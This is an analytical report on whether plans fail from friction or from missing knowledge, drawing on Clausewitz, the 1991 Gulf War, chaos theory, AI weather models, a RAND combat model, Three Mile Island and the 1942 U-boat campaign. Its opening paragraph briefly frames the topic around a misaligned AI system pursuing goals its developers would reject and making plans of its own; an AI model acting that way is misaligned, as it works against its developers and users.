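# Friction and missing knowledge as causes of plan failure

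## What Clausewitz meant by friction, and what a knowledge gap is

When a plan fails, the explanation is usually either that the planner lacked important knowledge or that the plan met with friction, a military term for the bad luck, breakdowns, slips and small faults that pile up as people carry out a plan. Many failures involve both. The proportions still matter, because more thought or a better search can supply missing knowledge but can do much less about a snapped cable. They matter in engineering and medicine as well as in war, and in arguments about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system would also make plans, and some of them would fail.

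Two failures from the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, show the difference between friction and a knowledge gap. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) describes both. Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, had worked on the official survey of the air campaign.

On the second and third nights of that campaign, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the strikes planned for the F-117, a stealth aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs. Crews had to see a target to hold a laser on it, so when cloud blocked their view they turned back or missed. Watts gives no indication that planners had picked the wrong targets or that the crews did not know their job. The weather stayed bad often enough that Buster Glosson, the general who headed the air planning, came to see it as his "number-one problem", ahead of the Iraqi Air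 Force.

The other failure concerned Iraq's nuclear programme, which the coalition had set out to destroy. In the last days of the war, US intelligence listed eight nuclear targets and believed that bombing had destroyed five and damaged two. International inspectors later found about 39 facilities at 19 sites. After Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Iraqis gave up on plutonium, which needs large reactors that are easy to hit, and turned to enriching uranium. They worked in secret, using three methods in parallel and hiding behind front companies and decoy buildings. Coalition planners never understood how this system worked, which mattered more than the missing locations. Before the war, intelligence estimated that Iraq was some years from a bomb, perhaps a decade or more. David Kay, who led several of the inspections, later estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 24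 months from a first crude device.

The bombing halted the work and damaged or scattered much of the equipment, but the programme survived. Clear skies would not have changed that, because even crews with perfect bombs need to be told where to aim. Missing knowledge can also take longer to notice than bad weather. A crew that cannot see its target knows at once that the strike has failed, whereas the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, seems to have believed for some time after the war that the nuclear programme was gone.

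Watts classes both failures as friction and calls the nuclear one a textbook case. He has good authority for this, though it sounds odd.

### Friction in *On War*

Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who had fought against Napoleon, discusses friction in a short chapter of *On War* (Book One, Chapter 7). His widow published the unfinished book after his death. The chapter's central claim is that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He compares a commander to a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey by evening, four or five leagues on a good road. At the last station but one, the traveller finds no fresh horses, or only bad ones. Then he meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and he is glad to arrive at all. In the standard modern translation, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare*, these troubles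 are "countless minor incidents—the kind you can never really foresee", and together they lower performance well below what the plan called for.

Clausewitz also explained why armies suffer from this so badly. A battalion consists of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay, even though in theory the battalion moves as one when its commander gives an order. Friction occurs throughout an army, rather than at a few points an engineer can reach, as in a machine, so chance can act on it everywhere. His example of chance is the weather. Fog can keep a gun from firing at the right moment or a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. The two nights of cloud over Baghdad are another example.

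A general can't list these incidents in advance, but he can be sure there will be plenty of them, and Clausewitz wanted him to plan accordingly and not expect a precision that friction rules out. So the total is fairly predictable even though the items are not. (He thought an army's habituation to war could ease friction somewhat.)

Clausewitz also thought that nobody could measure friction's effects. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, disagreed. According to the Dupuy Institute, he noticed that the share of soldiers exposed to enemy fire is about seven times as high in a company of 200 as in an army group of 100,000, but the company's casualty rate in intensive combat can be up to 70 times as high. Dupuy attributed the remaining factor of ten to friction, which he thought made a large force's weapons lose far more of their effectiveness than a small force's. He found a similar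 pattern in earlier wars. But the factor of ten would include the effects of anything that differences in exposure don't explain. Units that sat idle because their commander didn't know where the enemy was would contribute to it, as would units stuck in mud.

Clausewitz would arguably have wanted that. In the next chapter of *On War*, he names four things that make war a resistant medium (danger, bodily exertion, information and friction) and then groups them all under "a general friction". He therefore uses the word for both the whole and one of its parts, which has confused readers ever since. Poor information is part of the whole. His earlier writing also counted it as a source of friction. Watts reports that Clausewitz listed eight sources in an 1812 essay for the Prussian crown prince, and the first three were insufficient knowledge of the enemy, rumours, and uncertainty about one's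 own strength and position.

Clausewitz counted bad information as part of friction, so the distinction between friction and missing knowledge is not his. American officers usually speak of "fog and friction", which wrongly suggests that he treated the two separately.

### Watts's eight sources, and then three

Watts went through *On War* to compile a fuller list than Clausewitz left. Like the 1812 list, it has eight entries, but they are different. The right-hand column below sorts them by whether they concern knowledge, which Watts did not do.

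| Source of general friction (Watts) | Is it about missing knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Danger | No. Fear spoils thinking and acting, even in people who know what to do. |
| Physical exertion | No, for the same reason. |
| Uncertain and imperfect information | Yes. |
| Friction in the narrow sense: resistance within one's own forces | No. |
| Chance events that nobody can readily foresee | No, so long as nobody could have foreseen them. |
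| Physical and political limits on the use of force | Only if the planner overlooked a limit. |
| Unpredictable interaction with the enemy | Partly. A spy can learn a decision the enemy has taken, but not one he has yet to take. |
| Mismatch between ends and means | Often. The planner may hold all the facts and fail to see that the means cannot deliver the end. |

Watts's main example of a mismatch is Vietnam, where the US Army counted enemy dead but the aim was a South Vietnamese state that could defend itself. More intelligence reports might not have helped, because somebody had to notice that killing enemy soldiers did not lead to such a state.

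Later in the study he reduces the eight to three. The first is the limits of human bodies and minds, which the stress of combat makes worse. The second is that information is scattered across places, times and people's heads, so a commander can never get all the information he or she needs. The third is that combat tends to magnify small differences into large and unpredictable results.

Only the scattering of information is plainly about knowledge. The limits of the mind include both slips, such as a tired pilot flipping the wrong switch, and knowledge gaps. An analyst who has all the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion has a knowledge gap that a better thinker would not have had. Small differences that nobody could have detected belong with friction, because no planner can be at fault for missing them.

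Watts considers the objection that general friction covers so much of war that the concept is too imprecise, and grants that dividing it into parts could be useful. Another reason to divide it is that if friction includes everything from a wrong map to a flat tyre, the claim that no one can eliminate it is almost certainly true but leaves open how much a planner could gain by knowing more or thinking better.

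### Three classes and a test

A *knowledge gap* is a fact or rule that the planner lacked, that somebody could have found out beforehand, and that would have changed the plan. Some gaps are *closable by reasoning*, meaning that better inference from evidence the planner already had would have filled them. Others are *closable only by observation*, meaning that somebody had to run a test, search, ask a person who knew, or try the thing out.

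In this report, *friction* without "general" in front of it means chance events, breakdowns, human slips and combinations of small faults that nobody could have individually foreseen when the plan was made. One form of friction is an *execution error*, in which an agent knows the step and has the plan but still gets the step wrong.

This is a working classification. It helps with sorting cases, and someone with other purposes could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

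A missing fact counts as a knowledge gap only if somebody could have found it out beforehand. Without that condition, every failure would count as a failure of knowledge and none as friction, because after any failure it is easy to name a fact that would have saved the plan, such as the presence of the cloud. Sorting a case properly therefore means asking what somebody would have had to know, who would have had to know it, by when, and whether that person could have inferred it from what was already at hand.

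The air planners who sent the F-117s did not know that low cloud would cover Baghdad on two particular nights in January. They had spent some five months scripting the first two days of the campaign in detail, and they needed this fact while they were writing. No one can forecast cloud for a given night that far ahead, and no one could have inferred it from old records. So this was friction, at least for the scripted part of the campaign.

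The nuclear case is different. Before the bombing began, the coalition's intelligence staff and planners needed to know where the sites were and what the Iraqis were doing in them. They might have worked out part of this by reasoning. An analyst who remembered Osirak and assumed that Iraq still wanted a bomb had grounds to suspect that the next attempt would do without large reactors, although hindsight makes that inference look easier than it was. But reasoning could not have produced a list of 19 locations. Someone had to go and look for the sites, and the Iraqis were deceiving the international inspectors assigned to do so.

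In January 1991, plenty of Iraqis knew the facts the coalition was missing, whereas nobody knew months ahead what the weather over Baghdad would be on a given night. The coalition arguably had no realistic way to learn those facts, since inspectors only got proper access after Iraq had lost the war, so "could have found out" is a matter of degree.

### Cases that resist sorting

Weather also produces awkward cases, such as a fault whose frequency the planner knows but whose timing he doesn't. The US Air Weather Service compared the Gulf War's weather with 14 years of records, in a report now in the online archive GulfLINK (1996). In January 1991, cloud below 10,000 feet covered an average of 3.4 eighths of the sky over Baghdad, compared with the usual 1.7. Air Force statisticians put the chance of such a month at under 2.5 percent, but that figure can't be very firm because it rests on 14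 winters.

It seems best to treat how often cloud comes as a matter of knowledge, and which nights it comes as friction. A planner who ignores a rate already in the files has a knowledge gap that reasoning could close. If the planner allowed for an ordinary winter and got a one-in-forty winter instead, that bad luck is also friction.

It is not entirely clear which of these happened in 1991. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, planners expected fronts to pass in two days and leave three to five clear days behind them, so they had made some allowance for bad weather, but the fronts stayed. The Air Weather Service, however, suspected that the clear months from August to December 1990 had led commanders to discount the weather. Those months were poor evidence about January, for which 14 years of records were on file.

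Friction can also get its force from a decision. Before the war pilots had trained to attack at low level, to avoid surface-to-air missiles. By the third day commanders had concluded that anti-aircraft guns were the main danger, and they ordered bombing from above 10,000 feet. The same Air Weather Service report, on GulfLINK, gives the consequence. For low-level attacks, with a limit of 1,000 feet, cloud would have been too low only 1 to 2 percent of the time. With the limit at 10,000 feet it was too low about 33 percent of the time. Both figures describe the same bad winter, so the change of altitude multiplied the lost time at least sixteenfold, while the freak weather roughly doubled the cloud. (The F-117s already flew at medium altitude, so their two bad nights owed nothing to the change.)

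This failure had three causes, so anyone who allows only one cause per failure has to leave out two of them. The first was a fact about Iraq's defences: the guns were the main threat, which the coalition learned by flying into them. The second was that flying higher would make cloud matter far more, which the coalition could have inferred from the weather records. The third was the doubling, and only that was luck.

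The last difficult case is an obstacle that people foresee but cannot remove. The Air Weather Service judged, in the summary of its conclusions on GulfLINK, that its own forecasters had done well despite the poor weather. Even if it was right, the coalition still cancelled every F-117 sortie on 25 February 1991, the second day of the ground offensive, because of the weather. A good forecast can prevent a wasted flight, but it cannot clear the cloud. How we classify this case depends on the "by when" part of the test. If the forecast came after the plan was fixed, the cloud was friction for that plan. If the planners knew about the cloud while they could still change the plan, but had nothing that would work in it, the problem was a lack of means rather than missing knowledge or friction.

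One layer of cloud stops all aircraft together, so sending more would not have helped. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which a single event disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Waiting for another night could help, and the war lasted 43 days. Extra time is a form of *spare capacity*, which covers any extra units, time, strength or alternative routes that let a plan survive faults nobody predicted individually. Watts also expected that satellite-guided bombs, which do not need a clear view of the target, might at last begin to ease the problem, unless the enemy managed to jam the signal.

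## The case that friction cannot be planned away

Satellite guidance deals with one source of friction, but Watts thinks technology cannot go on removing sources until few are left. He expects that if technology holds friction down in some areas, friction will "simply balloon in others", often in ways nobody can predict. The case for his view draws on military history, but also on the arithmetic of plans with many steps, the mathematics of processes that magnify small differences, and a sociologist's theory of industrial accidents.

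### Many steps, each nearly reliable

If a plan has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others turn out, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99 percent each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the plan will probably fail even though each step almost always succeeds. At 99.9 percent per step, the plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

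When failures are rare, a plan's chance of success depends roughly on the expected number of failures across all its steps. A plan of 100 steps with a 1 percent failure rate per step has one expected failure, as does a plan of 1,000 steps with a 0.1 percent rate. Each succeeds about 37 percent of the time. A planner who cuts the failure rate to a tenth can therefore attempt a plan ten times as long at the same odds, and people who use their improvements that way will see as many plans fail as before.

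Clausewitz remarked that the least important man in a battalion can hold it up. If each of a battalion's 700 men does his part 999 times in 1,000, the battalion will carry out an order without a lapse only about half the time.

But the 37 percent figure assumes that the steps fail independently. If all 100 steps depend on one cause, such as clear weather that comes 99 percent of the time, the plan succeeds 99 percent of the time. Real plans usually lie between full independence and a single shared cause. The calculation also leaves out repair. If a crew notices and fixes nine out of ten failed steps in time, each step's success rate rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, and the plan's rises from 37 to 90 percent. Finally, the calculation treats every step as either done or failed, but Clausewitz's traveller did arrive, and most of the incidents Clausewitz describes only slow an army down.

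A more basic problem with using pⁿ to argue about friction is that the formula doesn't distinguish between causes of failure. The 1 percent of steps that fail could all fail because of wrong maps. The conclusion that nobody can plan friction away also requires p to have a ceiling below 1 that no amount of learning will raise. That seems right for human slips. But how high the ceiling is matters a great deal, because a 100-step plan succeeds 99 times in 100 if each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time.

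### Processes that magnify small differences

Planning may never remove all friction, in part because some facts may be beyond any planner's reach. Pierre-Simon de Laplace, a French mathematical physicist of Clausewitz's time, would have disagreed. Watts recounts that Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. Laplace held that such a mind could calculate the whole past and future, and that what people call chance is only their ignorance. If he was right, all friction comes from gaps in knowledge that a good enough mind with good enough data could close.

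Henri Poincaré, a French mathematician, agreed with Laplace that every event has a cause but did not think this made every event predictable. In 1890 he showed that as few as three bodies attracting one another by gravity can move so irregularly that he did not try to draw the result. He later wrote that even someone who knew all the laws of nature would know the starting situation only approximately. A small error at the start often leads to only a small error in the forecast, but in some processes it grows into an enormous one, and people then attribute the outcome to chance.

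One short equation, which Watts recommends trying on a calculator, can either shrink small errors or magnify them. You start with a number x between 0 and 1, compute k·x·(1 − x), use the answer as the new x, and repeat. With k set at 2, every starting value strictly between 0 and 1 ends up at 0.5, so an error in the starting value doesn't affect the final result. With k set at 4, an error doubles on average at each step. Two starting values that differ by one part in a million are usually far apart after about 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Mathematicians call this behaviour *chaos*, meaning that small errors grow until detailed prediction fails, even though the rules are fixed and involve no randomness.

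The historian Alan Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, applied these ideas to war. A system is *nonlinear* if its output is out of proportion to its input, or if the whole differs from the sum of its parts. Clausewitz had compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, standing for popular hatred, chance and government policy. Beyerchen points out what a real pendulum does in that position. Over one magnet it soon settles. Over three equal magnets it darts from one to another in a long and intricate pattern, and the odds of repeating that pattern exactly are vanishingly small, although the pendulum obeys Newton's laws throughout. One can foresee the general kind of pattern, but not the path. (Beyerchen does not claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory, only that he saw war as a messy mixture of order and unpredictability.)

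Beyerchen also notes that Poincaré used the word "chance" for several things. When many small causes combine, the results follow a bell curve, and a statistician can at least state the odds. When a process magnifies a tiny cause, people may be able to state only the odds, and sometimes not even those. Poincaré also used the word for the surprise when two parts of the world that people study separately turn out to affect each other.

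On Beyerchen's reading, Clausewitz's friction comes mostly from small causes that have large effects. People can trace a defeat back to a missing horseshoe nail, but nobody could have calculated beforehand which nail would matter. Surprises that arise between parts of a situation studied separately look more like knowledge gaps, because someone who had studied the parts together might have seen the trouble coming.

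### How much foresight better measurement buys

A planner might accept all this and simply ask for better measurements. How much they help follows from a short calculation. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e₀ that doubles every T days. After t days the error is e₀·2^(t/T). If the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size E, then it lasts for

t = T·log₂(E/e₀) days.

Dividing the initial measurement error e₀ by ten extends the forecast by T·log₂10, or about 3.3 times the doubling time T. If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds about 6.6 days of foresight. To gain a month, the forecaster has to measure about 33,000 times more precisely, because errors double 15 times in 30 days.

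The gain in foresight is small for the precision required, but it has no limit, since enough precision would allow a forecast to reach any distance ahead. Edward Lorenz, an American meteorologist, argued in 1969 that forecasts of the atmosphere do have a limit. Small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If, to take invented numbers, the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two and the third one, and the gains kept halving, an endless series of improvements would add only eight days in all. This limit is the *butterfly effect* in its strict sense. Meteorologists have long put it at roughly two weeks for detailed weather forecasts.

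Recent work has reopened the question. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 extrapolation from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Later simulations extended it a little. Zhang and colleagues, cited in the paper, estimated that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other simulations reach 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

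Their own experiment went much further. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to run a forecast from the recorded weather of 2020, compared it with what actually happened, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 starting times, this cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases, which they adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts showed detectable skill out to 33 days and useful skill, by the customary standard, out to 27.5 days.

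Nobody can forecast this way, because the method requires knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting conditions in real time remains an open problem. Some of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's faults. When they ran a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted starting conditions, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Still, they conclude that large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least a month in principle, and that fast-growing small errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

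That inference depends on how closely an AI model behaves like the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give reasons to doubt the resemblance. The AI weather models they examined lack the butterfly effect, and they attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. In a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, an AI model trained only on the slow variables, at coarse intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than a model trained on the complete data. But only the model trained on the complete data reproduced the explosive early growth of errors. Fast error growth also appeared when they ran Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, and the period of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

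They also trained AI models to run the weather backwards, and one of these stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past. That should be practically impossible physically, because even tiny errors grow extremely fast when weather runs in reverse. Since this kind of model can do it anyway, it is weak evidence of how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found a related weakness in four newer models that each produce a range of forecasts. Errors in these models spread to larger scales, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The clearest failure was NeuralGCM-ENS, whose forecasts began with far too little spread at scales of about 400 kilometres and never caught up. The other three began with nearly as much spread as that scale can hold, so they had little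 growth left to reproduce. These results come from a single five-day forecast from June 2021.

Two weeks still seems to be the rough limit for detailed forecasts in practice, but the limit in principle for large-scale weather is less certain than it used to be. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the theory needs revisiting, since AI models seem to learn how small motions affect large ones without inheriting the rapid error growth of the small ones. The dispute would have made little difference to the planners of the Baghdad strikes, who needed their forecast months ahead.

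### A battle that extra troops can lose

An enemy, unlike the weather, reacts to the planner. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a report for the research organisation RAND, studied how reactions affect prediction in about the simplest battle a computer can simulate. Analysts already knew that strengthening one side in a combat model occasionally made that side's result worse. Watts gives a full set of rules for one version of the RAND model.

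| Rule | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Loses at each step | Red's current strength ÷ 2,048 | Blue's current strength ÷ 512 |
| Calls for reinforcements when | Red outnumbers it 4 to 1 or more, or it falls below 80% of its starting strength | Its numerical advantage is 2.5 to 1 or less, or it falls below 80% of its starting strength |
| Reinforcements | Up to 5 blocks of 300, each arriving after 70 steps | The same |
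| Withdraws, and so loses, when | Red outnumbers it 10 to 1 or more, or it falls below 70% of its starting strength | Its numerical advantage is 1.5 to 1 or less, or it falls below 70% of its starting strength |

A Blue soldier does four times as much damage as a Red one. Without reinforcements or withdrawals, the sides are evenly matched when Red has twice as many soldiers as Blue, because under these loss rules a side's fighting power rises with the square of its numbers.

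If Blue starts with 830 troops, the model gives sensible results. Blue beats any Red force from 1,500 to 2,696 troops and loses to any larger force up to 3,500, the largest tried. If Blue starts with 500, Red can win with 884 troops but lose with 1,623, and the winner changes several times between those two sizes.

Dewar and colleagues attribute the reversals to decisions that depend on the state of the battle. One extra soldier may bring a side to its threshold a step earlier or later, which shifts the arrival of 300 men by the same amount. That changes the ratio that triggers the other side's next decision, and so on. Watts reports that the team ruled out rounding errors and badly chosen time steps as causes. They also showed that the dynamics of a simplified version, in which only the force ratio triggers reinforcements and these are unlimited, meet four mathematical conditions typical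 of chaos. When they scripted the reinforcements in advance, the reversals generally disappeared.

In the model, a rigid schedule for reinforcements restores predictability, but a commander who has fixed the schedule beforehand cannot send reinforcements when they turn out to be needed. Planning this way may therefore make the outcome more predictable but worse for him.

The model also leaves out chance. Anyone with the exact rules and numbers can run it to find the winner, so its reversals are a problem only for commanders who have approximate counts of the enemy, as all real commanders do. Adding small random variations to the model's parameters usually smooths the reversals into a gradual change in the odds. A planner could then still know roughly how likely he was to win.

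It is unclear how much this applies to real battles. Dewar and colleagues warned that it was "too easy to presume" a connection between mathematical chaos and the chaos of war, and said that the question needed serious thought and research. Watts offers his study as some of that research and calls the result suggestive, which is about as strong a claim as it supports. The model shows that two simple decision rules can be enough to make an outcome unpredictable, but nobody has shown that the conditions for this are present much of the time in real battles.

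### Normal accidents

The best-known peacetime argument that some failures are unavoidable is in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book by the American sociologist Charles Perrow about nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other hazardous systems. Perrow called an accident normal if it follows from the way a system is built, however rarely it happens.

Two properties together make a system prone to such accidents. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned or expected, and that the people in charge cannot see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that one event follows another with little slack. The process cannot be paused, its steps must come in a set order, and the only buffers are those the designers put in. In Perrow's account, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are bad but easy to understand. A university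 is complex but loosely coupled, so its problems rarely spread quickly. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

His main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., workers were trying to clear a blocked filter that cleaned water for the plant's steam system. Water probably leaked into an air line that served the plant's instruments, and the pumps that fed the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but no water got through because somebody had left two valves shut, most likely after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were shut.

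The reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and within seconds the reactor shut itself down, though its fuel kept giving off heat, as nuclear fuel does after a shutdown. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it jammed open. Its light on the control panel still went out, because the light tracked the electrical signal to close the valve rather than the valve's position. The operators therefore thought the valve was shut while cooling water poured out.

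Emergency pumps came on after about two minutes and began replacing the lost water. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the fuel, but they had one for the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and it showed the level there rising. Their training had taught them to fear a full pressuriser, which would make pressure hard to control, so they cut back the emergency flow. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank while the reactor itself ran short. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The operators found and opened the two shut valves after eight minutes, but the relief valve stayed open for well over two hours, until somebody closed a second valve behind it. One operator said that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it. About half the core melted in the accident.

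Much of this fits Perrow's account well. The filter, the air line and the jammed valve had no obvious connection, but they combined in the way Beyerchen describes, where two parts of the world that are studied separately affect each other. But the steps were not all the same kind of failure. The jammed valve was a breakdown, and leaving the backup valves shut was probably an execution error. Cutting the emergency flow was neither, because the operators did what they had learned to do, which was wrong for this case.

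Some people knew about the operators' mistake before the accident at Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and was not damaged. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island later found that Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, had warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. He wanted new instructions for operators, but Three Mile Island's operators had not received them when their own valve stuck, 18 months after the one at Davis-Besse. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, has argued on grounds like these that Three Mile Island was a management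 failure, not a normal accident. By the test set out earlier, the operators' decisive mistake came from a knowledge gap that a single letter could have closed.

A defender of Perrow could answer that Dunn's warning stands out only because of the accident that followed. Manufacturers, regulators and plant owners receive many reports of odd events, most of which lead to nothing, and before an accident it is hard to tell which ones matter. Even if the letter had gone out, it would have dealt with only one sequence of events. A plant with thousands of parts has more possible combinations than anyone can list, so another would have occurred eventually.

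The point about hindsight has some force in general, but less here, since Dunn had picked out the right report and described the danger correctly. The point about other combinations is better. It preserves the theory but gives up its best example, because anyone who relies on it must concede that knowledge could have prevented this accident and claim only that it couldn't have prevented them all. That claim is hard to refute, because almost any accident looks like a unique combination when described in enough detail. It also leaves open how often new combinations would occur, which is what a plant owner wants to know. Perrow also doubted that adding safety devices would help much, since each is one more part that can interact with the rest, but that question belongs with spare capacity.

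### Less friction than the enemy

A commander, unlike a plant operator, has an opponent who also faces friction. This is central to Watts's theory. He argues that the difference in general friction between the two sides is what matters in combat, and that trying to reduce one's own to nearly nothing is "a false issue". Even a modest advantage may have very large consequences, because fighting can magnify small differences. He accepts that equipment, training and tactics can produce such an advantage, and he cites air-combat trials in which better shared information did.

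The claim that friction cannot be planned away is less gloomy than it sounds, because a general can still plan to suffer less of it than his enemy. That advantage matters only where there is an enemy. The operators at Three Mile Island had no opponent, so being less confused than somebody else would not have helped them.

Claims that one side has less friction than the other, or that friction has not diminished over time, seem to require a way to measure it. Watts admits that no common measure exists. He suggests comparing how fast each side completes its cycle of decisions and how many workable options each has left. On that basis he judges that friction influenced the 1991 Gulf War about as much as it did the German invasion of France in 1940. But he grants that neither comparison detects a poor fit between ends and means. Beyerchen had also cautioned him that a side's options are more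 like a shape that keeps changing than a single number. Watts concedes that people may be longing for simple measures "where none are possible".

The difficulty also affects Watts's own conclusion. In late 1995, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who encouraged the study, asked him whether general friction had been declining in recent decades. Watts thought it had not, but without a measure he could offer only a judgement.

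## The case that most plans fail for want of knowledge

Laplace's determinism supports the view that better knowledge would have saved most failed plans. He imagined an intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain", and which could foresee people's decisions as well as the paths of planets. In *Essay on probabilities*, he held that a choice seems to have no causes only because the mind loses sight of the elusive reasons behind it. If he was right, a planner could in principle know an enemy's next move.

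His best evidence came from astronomy. Comets had long seemed to appear at random, and people feared them as omens. Edmond Halley, an English astronomer, noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed much the same path and concluded that they were one comet. Alexis Clairaut, a French mathematician, then calculated how far the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay its next return, and the comet returned in 1759 within about a month of the date he predicted.

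Halley and Clairaut needed both clever reasoning and other people's recorded observations of the sky. Laplace's imagined intelligence has unlimited data and reasoning power, but humans cannot get sufficiently exact data for some processes because they are chaotic. This does not settle how many ordinary failures come from a lack of data or analysis that somebody could have supplied.

### Lifting the fog of war

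In the 1990s some American officers thought technology would soon supply the data. The best known was Admiral William Owens, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1994 to 1996, who later wrote *Lifting the Fog of War*. He wanted to connect satellites, drones and other sensors to commanders and precision weapons in a "system of systems". Watts quotes a forecast from this period that American commanders would "see and understand everything on a battlefield". He also quotes a six-month study at a Washington policy centre, whose participants expected to have near-perfect information within minutes or seconds and to deny it entirely to the enemy.

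Seeing everything on a battlefield would not mean understanding it. A sensor can find a tank, but it can't show what the tank's commander intends, or whether destroying it will help win the war. An enemy who knows about the sensors will also try to hide from or mislead them, as the Iraqis did with their nuclear sites. Better information does help (fighter crews with a data link did better in trials), but the forecasts went much further than that.

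The second Iraq war was a later example. By July 2004, more than a year after the major fighting had ended, Watts thought it far from clear that the United States would get the stable and fairly democratic country it wanted. He called the performance of American forces in that fighting exemplary. He attributed the trouble that followed to general friction, in the form of a mismatch between ends and means, but much of it looks like missing knowledge. Governing Iraq after its government had gone required knowledge that satellites could not supply. The episode therefore counts against Owens, but not against the broader claim that plans mostly fail for want of knowledge.

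### Predicting the enemy's reply

Planners may be able to infer some of what sensors miss. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, wrote in 1871 that nobody could be at all sure a plan would survive the first encounter with the enemy's main body. Many readers take Clausewitz to have thought much the same, since he stressed that the enemy reacts. Terence Holmes disagrees, arguing in *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War* (2007) that Clausewitz wanted planners to predict the enemy's responses and allow for them. Clausewitz knew that friction makes any plan very hard to carry out, and he relied on the gifted commander to carry it out anyway.

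Holmes corrects a common picture of what Clausewitz believed, but Clausewitz may have expected too much of generals. Predicting the enemy's move should work well when one move is clearly better than the rest, and less well when he has several good moves or may choose a worse one because nobody expects it.

After going to war with the United States in December 1941, Germany made an obvious move and sent its submarines, the U-boats, to attack shipping off the American coast.

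### The U-boats off the American coast

The political scientist Eliot Cohen and the historian John Gooch used this campaign as one of five cases in *Military Misfortunes* (1990). Doughty's *A Review Essay on Military Misfortunes* lists the others as Gallipoli in 1915, the fall of France in 1940, the defeat of an American army in Korea in 1950, and Israel's defence in 1973. Cohen and Gooch classify failures as failures to learn, to anticipate or to adapt (quoted in Sloan 2019). Roughly, a force fails to learn when it ignores the lessons of recent experience, to anticipate when it neglects sensible precautions against a known danger, and to adapt when it can't cope with events as they unfold.

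Failure to learn fits the knowledge view best, and the book's example is the campaign of 1942. The Naval Submarine League puts the losses off the east coast at 13 ships, totalling 95,000 tons, in one 16-day period. Tankers made up 70 percent of that tonnage. In May, U-boats sank 41 ships in the Gulf of Mexico. Usually only six U-boats were on station at a time during the campaign.

The Americans had access to almost all the knowledge that could have reduced these losses. According to *The AAF in the Battle of the Atlantic*, a history of the US Army Air Forces, the military situation implied that the U-boats would come as soon as they could. In London, the Admiralty's submarine tracking room followed the first boats west in January and warned Washington.

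The British also knew what to do about U-boats. They had sailed merchant ships in convoys, groups escorted by warships, since 1939, and the US Navy had escorted convoys in the First World War. British experience suggested that even a weakly escorted convoy was better than none. In a wide ocean, forty ships together are not much easier to find than one, so most U-boats will miss them all, and a U-boat that attacks gives itself away to the escorts. Yet senior American officers believed that such a convoy was worse than none, because it collected the targets in one place.

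Running convoys well required an organisation, which the British had built up over two years. *The Campaign in American Waters* records that at the start of 1942 their Western Approaches Command controlled 25 escort groups, with about 165 ships in total. The tracking room combined intercepted signals, radio bearings and sightings into a single estimate of where the U-boats were. Cohen and Gooch thought that the Americans had been more willing to adopt British equipment and tactics than their way of organising the fight. The US Army's air crews had been neither responsible for hunting submarines nor trained to do it until the attack on Pearl Harbor, when they suddenly had to do a great deal of it.

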